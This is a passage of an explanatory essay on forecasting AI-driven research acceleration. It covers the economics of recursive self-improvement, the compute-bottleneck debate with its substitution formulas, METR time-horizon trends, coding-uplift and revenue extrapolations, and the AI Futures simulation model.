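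The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace this assumption with quantities that companies could already measure. They ask when AI could accelerate its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The answer is a product of three terms:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

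Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In the standard equation, the last two terms multiply to 1 under full automation, so the condition becomes r > 1. If people still do much of the work, the second term is smaller and r has to be larger.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Across past models, the score has risen by about 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, and they assume a doubling of software efficiency has the same effect. Under these assumptions, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

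For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16 points gained since Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. In a survey published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from AI at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimate their uplift and labour is only one input to research. But an average over the whole period does not show the upward trend, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

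The conclusion also depends on which estimate of software progress is used to calculate r. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain a year, an estimate for the first stage of training. They also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all stages. With research inputs unchanged, that figure would raise r to about 2.1 and cut the threshold to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. Faster growth in inputs would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which the calculation leaves out.

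A company also has several feedback loops at once. Cunningham and colleagues report that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) worked out when growth accelerates in a network of technologies that improve one another. Suppose that a 1% improvement in training methods speeds up progress in training methods by 0.7% and progress in running costs by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in running costs speeds up progress in running costs by 0.7% and in training methods by 0.4%. Neither technology can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. The general condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these responses exceeds 1. The network can also include hardware and revenue, since better AI earns money that buys more chips, although this loop is slower than the software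 loop.

A network can also stall because of its weakest part. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that greatly improves one of two processes a system needs. If the total cost is the sum of the two, the unimproved process soon makes up nearly all of it, and improving the other process further makes almost no difference. Some processes are also near their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

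### The compute objection

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. They could plan better ones and waste fewer, but at some point all of them would be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion and states it with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

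Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1, today's level. ρ (rho) describes how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ is below zero and labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero. With K fixed at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). If the two inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2, but only twice at ρ = −1.

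The table gives the pace for several amounts of labour, with experiment compute held fixed and labour and compute weighted equally. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
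| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The column for a thousandfold increase is probably the most relevant to the early part of a takeoff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. If expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands.

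Critics at Epoch AI put ρ at about −0.4, the value that a 2014 study found for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, adding AI researchers, however many, could not make software progress six times as fast. Davidson was told that economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and 100 times.

A ceiling on research effort does more than limit the top speed. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once effort stops growing, the pace falls. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case:

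- If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, so that labour can replace compute, the condition is the familiar r > 1.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1 (ρ = 0), only labour's share of r counts. With two thirds of the weight on compute, r has to exceed 3.
- If the elasticity is below 1, growth cannot explode unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

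Even the middle case requires high returns. Ho and Whitfill note that it divides their estimates of r by three, which puts all the central values below 1. Davidson thinks the returns are "comfortably good enough" if ρ is 0, but this requires an r well up in the range of 1 to 4, or a smaller weight on compute. Even with equal weights, r would have to exceed 2.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

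Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at AI companies, so that forecasters would not have to rely on estimates from manufacturing. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix.

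In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that compute per employee rose by more than 2.5% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. At face value, labour and compute are good substitutes and the compute objection fails.

The second version assumes that experiments are informative only if they are reasonably close in size to the company's largest training runs. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Each experiment has become more expensive because training runs have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable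 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the simple version were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. But they had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. After the adjustment, headcount is almost the only thing left for prices to explain, so an estimate near zero is not very surprising.

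Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define training and experiments differently. But if estimates for one company in one year can differ this much, the assumption of a constant ratio over a decade is weak. Whitfill and Wu's result is good evidence that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier, but it tells us little about whether they do.

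### Replies to the objection

Several of the replies in Forethought's note concern how far economists' estimates can be extrapolated. Most of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

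These are good reasons to distrust −0.4 as a figure for AI research, but they don't show that the true value is close to zero. Davidson's argument for a value near zero is that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input has become abundant. Factories need years to do this, but fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks. Even complete adjustment only brings ρ to 0, though, and r must then still be large enough to make up for the weight on compute.

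Davidson also considers how much unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress. He finds it implausible that the ceiling is below tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it is below thirtyfold, because these researchers could improve every part of the system, design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. From this he derives a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The argument rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

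His most important reply is that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to software efficiency, so research effort does too, whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1 again.

The speed of takeoff can depend heavily on whether more efficient software allows more experiments. Suppose that unlimited AI labour arrives at once, that ρ is −0.2, that λ and β are both 1, and that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. If the number of experiments stays fixed, progress jumps to 32 times today's pace and then slows as ideas get harder to find. Software becomes 32 times more efficient in about six months, by which time the pace has fallen back to today's, and a thousandfold improvement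 takes about 17 years. If each experiment instead needs proportionally less computing power as software becomes more efficient, the pace stays at 32 times today's and the thousandfold improvement takes about six weeks.

Sceptics answer that useful experiments also come to need more computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, efficiency gains cancel out, because a method that reduces the compute needed for an experiment also lets the company train a more capable frontier model, and an experiment close to that frontier needs as much compute as before. The company could avoid this by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and using all the gains to run more experiments. For a time, its AI researchers would then need less compute to run but would not get smarter.

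Davidson adds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, as they already do when they predict a large model's performance from small training runs. He also says that the objection "proves too much". Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. Software progress did not slow, as it should have if those experiments were essential.

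The finding by Gundlach and colleagues weakens this historical argument. If most of the measured gains appear only in large runs, growth in training compute may have sustained software progress while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. It could not do so with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this risk with an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute. But they also suggest that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

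Davidson's last reply is that AI may have several routes to further progress, such as better tools around a model or AI-generated training data, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Such a route could plausibly produce a growth spurt, but to sustain an explosion it must also allow large gains before it levels off and keep improving the AI's ability to do research.

In May 2025 Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that an explosion would happen despite compute bottlenecks, with effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He argued that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so he expected bottlenecks to matter little before then. This seems optimistic, because in the table above the pace at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third of the pace at ρ = 0 when labour has grown a thousandfold.

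### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the same historical data will not resolve these disagreements, and propose three kinds of experiment. The first would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. If the share is large and AI cannot produce such data itself, an explosion is less likely. The second would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how many useful innovations they find. The third would check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledge that few organisations can afford to run this last test at the frontier, because it requires a frontier training run.

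Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Gundlach and colleagues came close to the third proposal with their retraining study, although they tested old designs in small runs and had to extrapolate to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test of AI labour, which METR published in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train fastest. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on AI and experiments. The result comes from a single run on a small and heavily optimised problem. It suggests that buying more AI labour brought sharply diminishing returns with the agents of that time, but newer agents may get further before they level off.

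In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to run randomised trials of labour and compute. They suggested two cheaper substitutes. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. They also asked companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve the estimates of r at little cost.

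A modest trial could rule out only the tightest bottlenecks. With ten times the labour and fixed compute, the formula predicts that research would go 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −1, 2.8 times if it is −0.2 and 3.2 times if it is 0. The last two results would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, even though a ρ of −0.2 limits the speedup to 32 times and a ρ of 0 sets no limit. They would be easier to tell apart with a thousand times the labour, when the predicted speedups are 10 and 32 times. No company could hire enough people for that trial, but one might be able to run enough AI researchers.

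## How do forecasters date the start of the window?

The growth equation describes how fast progress would be once AI does the research, but not when that would begin. To date the start of the window, forecasters choose a quantity that has risen steadily, decide what level would mean that AI can take over the work, and extend the trend to that level. The milestone they usually try to date is the Automated Coder. Their most common measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

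### How METR measures a time horizon

METR keeps a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. To find out how long the tasks take, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without a reliable time, it falls back on an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators fit a logistic curve to the results. Its simplest form is

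chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because the model's chance of success is one half when t equals h. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter as long.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The skilled person is also someone who knows little about the project beforehand, like a new hire, and an established employee might need much less time. The task must be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

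The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks with very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its accuracy

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it had fallen to about 3.6 months, or 110 days, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models now reach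 horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

METR needed those tasks because the old ones were almost too easy to measure the latest models. In January 2026 it had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks the larger collection was also too small. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

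The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A possible bias from how METR assigned tasks remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and the true doubling time differs from the estimate.

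Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models are now well past that range, so the finding is more reason to distrust trends fitted to the early years than to distrust the recent trend.

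### From 27 hours to a date

Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the doublings take about 22 months, which puts the date in the autumn of 2028. If the threshold is instead 100 work-years, reaching it takes 12.9 doublings, or about 46 months, which moves the date to the autumn of 2030.

These dates assume that the doubling time stays the same. If each doubling takes q times as long as the last, n doublings take

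3.6 × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (q = 0.9), the one-work-year threshold is about 17 months away and the 100-work-year threshold about 27 months away. The table also includes a shorter threshold and a curve that slows by 10% per doubling.

| Horizon taken to mean automation | Doublings from 27 hours | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
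|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| One work-year | 6.2 | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 100 work-years | 12.9 | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months |
| No finite length is enough | Unlimited | 36 months | Never | Never |

Measurement errors matter less than the choice of threshold and trend. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, every date in the constant column moves by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the 100-work-year date by about five months. Raising the threshold from one work-year to 100 adds 24 months, and at the higher threshold the two curved trends give dates five years apart. Even if METR measured today's models perfectly, forecasters would still disagree about whether the window opens in 2028 or 2034.

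The AI Futures Model is similarly sensitive to one parameter, which governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

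Past data do not settle the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But the doubling time has roughly halved since then. This could be the start of a faster-than-exponential curve, or a single change of pace followed by a new steady rate. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, favoured a version of the second explanation. It argued that companies had quickly scaled up reinforcement learning from a small base, and could no longer expand it so fast once it took a sizeable share of their computing power. It therefore predicted that seven-month doublings would return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, although a trend fitted over many models would take time to reflect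 one.

One argument for the faster curve is theoretical. An AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon. If AI is ever to reach that point, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than any exponential. The argument does not establish when that stage begins, and it could be after the Automated Coder.

The threshold is no easier to choose. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A high threshold makes sense because the horizon measures only 50% success on tidy tasks, whose lengths are based on how long they take people new to the project. A lower one might be enough because companies divide big projects into pieces, few of which would keep one engineer busy alone for a year. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that horizons of about six months would probably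 be enough to double the pace of companies' internal research. Yet the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a day. Anthropic's internal models may be ahead of the public ones, and AI may not account for all of the acceleration, but the guess now looks too high.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved most of the weight in its forecasts from the time horizon to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It is easier to identify the level of uplift that would indicate an Automated Coder, because such a system would, almost by definition, multiply coding output many times over, while nobody knows what time horizon it would need.

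The simplest version has three parameters. Uplift is 1 when AI contributes nothing, so forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1 and assume it grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

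The date depends much more on present uplift than on the threshold, because estimates of present uplift differ so much. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full simulation, delays the date by less than four months. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported that spring, the date would be September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and with 1.04 the date would be the spring of 2030. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2 before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which is directly relevant to this number.

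The growth rate also comes from weak data. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The model in use by then, Claude Mythos Preview, was also above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift grows more slowly.

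Kokotajlo answers the worry that staff exaggerate by arguing that a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate. This is true only if the exaggeration multiplies the excess (the uplift above 1), and the early excess is so small that a slight error in it greatly changes the estimated growth rate. If the true uplift at the first survey was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the excess doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every 1.4 months if it was 1.1.

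The trend also might not continue. Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, suggests that engineers may eventually be limited by how far they can trust an AI's reasoning and intentions, and that this trust may grow more slowly than the AI's technical skill. Uplift would then level off while benchmark scores kept rising.

### Revenue and the share of work automated

Customers pay for what AI does in practice, so revenue is a somewhat less artificial measure than benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project fits the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold with every 15-point rise in the score, which takes about a year. The forecaster then guesses what the leading company's annual revenue would be when it first has an Automated Coder.

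The guess about the revenue threshold is the weak point of this method. The project expects revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold. At those slower rates, a tenfold difference in the threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. A company that kept its best model for its own research could reach the milestone without any sign of it in its sales.

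The project's three methods, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave quite similar dates. Kokotajlo said the inputs were guesses made without working out the results, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the methods share a step. In the full model, each method only determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the same projection of effective compute turns all three answers into dates. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

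Kwa's alternative model tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, rather than time horizons. It assumes that people do the remaining tasks and are always the bottleneck. If AI does a share f of the tasks, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. As effective compute grows, the share rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

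The date depends most on how much more capability it takes to automate the next part of the work and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, which is β in the growth equation. To illustrate the first input, suppose AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, from Kwa's starting rates of fivefold for software and 2.6-fold for computing power. Reaching 99% would then take about 1,800 times more effective compute, or roughly three years, at the fast end of Kwa's range for automation, and about 1.3 billion times more, or roughly eight years, at the slow end. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date, but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

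### Compute anchored to the brain

Before forecasters had time horizons to extrapolate, their best-known method started from biology. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when a developer could afford it. One anchor for her estimate was the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years, or a billion seconds, which is about 10^24 operations if the brain performs about 10^15 a second. Another was the computation performed over the whole of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between the two. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

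The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so they are 17 years apart even if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the recent rate according to *METR Time Horizons*. How much computation the brain does is also poor evidence of how much computation a quite different learning method needs. The largest training runs had passed 10^24 operations by 2022, but the resulting models were far from replacing researchers. Forecasters have since turned to measures of what AI systems can do, which can at least be checked every few months.

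### Whether checkable tasks represent research

Forecasters who extrapolate the time horizon assume that models that do better on METR's tasks also do better at research. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, as METR's are, because the training program can reward a correct answer immediately. A choice of research direction can't be scored this way, and its results may take months to arrive.

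METR's studies have long shown that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole work instead of running automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Current models are far better than those, so the question is whether these gaps are closing.

In November 2026, METR tested models on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models had still clearly improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models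 a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Forecasters cannot extrapolate these ratings in doublings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

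The largest estimate of the gap comes from the writer Ramez Naam. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do real tasks inside the companies. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

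If the gap between time horizons on METR's tasks and on real work stays constant, it only delays the forecast dates. A 33-fold gap would delay them by about 18 months, which is five doublings at METR's pace of 3.6 months each. A widening gap is more serious, because time horizons on real work would then be doubling more slowly, and METR's doubling time would be the wrong one to extrapolate.

But Naam's figures probably exaggerate the gap. Naam did not have METR measurements for all of these models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. The conversion gives the best model of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. METR's November measurement, on a different set of tasks, was 27 hours at only 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an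 objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon will be very short however capable it is. Four months is also a short time to judge a growth rate.

How much the gap matters depends on the milestone. Tests can check much of coding, so METR's trend is reasonable evidence about the Automated Coder. It is much weaker evidence about the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. Halstead takes these results as a reason to expect both milestones sooner, although P-Zero's tasks also have checkable answers.

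## How do simulation models produce a date and a length?

Simulation models combine the growth equation with extrapolated trends. At each step, the program calculates how much of the research AI can do, how much faster this makes progress, and how capable AI will be by the next step. A single run therefore produces both a date and a length for takeoff. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has since revised, is the most detailed of these programs.

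### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model follows a leading AI company through three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate when that stage ends, the December version starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Growth in the horizon then slows if the company can't keep adding chips and staff at recent rates, and speeds up as AI helps with research. The forecaster can also assume that each doubling of the horizon requires less progress than the one before.

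The model divides coding into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. One kind of coding is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks that still need people limit total coding output for a long time. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher and depends on research taste. The model measures taste by the value of the experiments a researcher chooses and multiplies that value by the number of experiments to get total research effort. In the December version, the best researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest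 researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

This stage is short if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI reaches the taste of a median company researcher in May 2030, about when it makes coders ten times faster.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and its taste keeps improving towards a limit. With the median inputs, AI's taste doubles about once for every four doublings of effective compute. The best human researcher's experiments are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, so going from the median level to the best takes a roughly 200-fold increase in effective compute. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is three times as far above the median as the best human is, so its experiments are about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's (3.7 cubed). Reaching that level from the best human's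 takes a further increase of roughly 40,000-fold. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the first step would last a little over two years and the second more than four and a half, so a short window requires progress to accelerate.

### The ratio that decides whether taste is enough

The AI Futures Project summarises the third stage with a ratio, b. AI speeds up software research by some factor, compared with people working alone, and b is the time this factor takes to double divided by the time its previous doubling took. If the factor takes four months to double and then three months to double again, b is 0.75. The project calculates b for a simplified case in which research taste improves but coding and computing power do not, and it ignores the limits of intelligence.

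The formula follows from the growth equation. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the last. Because taste needs 1/m doublings of software to double once,

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, m exceeds β and b is below 1. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

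Suppose that the first doubling takes four months. If b is 0.7, the next takes 2.8 months and the one after that about 2.0, and all the doublings together add up to

4 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 13 months

Taste alone would then produce an explosion in little over a year. With the December model's median inputs, however, better taste speeds up research but doesn't produce an explosion by itself. β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Four doublings take 21 months and ten take nearly nine years.

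### What the repeated runs show

Nobody knows the right value for most inputs, so the forecasters give each one a range. The program draws a value from every range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. In this method, called Monte Carlo analysis, the share of runs with a given outcome becomes the model's probability for it. These probabilities reflect the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

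In the December analysis, with Lifland's inputs, b was below 1 in 38% of runs. It was 0.7 or less in 17% of runs, which is at least as aggressive as in the takeoff model published with AI 2027. But takeoff was as fast as that older model's median in 38% of runs, which matches the share with b below 1 only by coincidence. More runs were this fast than had b at 0.7 or less because the company keeps adding chips during takeoff and better coding still helps a little. The added chips also let many runs reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity. The median run took about five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

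| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | The model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the model's figures mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown errors were more likely to make the modelled takeoff too fast than too slow, but gave that less weight. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and said he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

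Some of the link between early and fast takeoffs comes from the choice of inputs. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a b below that of the AI 2027 model, about twice the share in all runs. One reason is that some inputs make automation more effective both before and after that milestone. The other is that the forecasters set the program to draw fast improvement in coding and fast improvement in taste together. That choice may be reasonable, but it makes the link partly an assumption, so the link cannot be evidence that early takeoffs will be fast.

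The December model also let new algorithms take effect without retraining. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added the leading company's training runs to the simulation, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The models behind AI 2027

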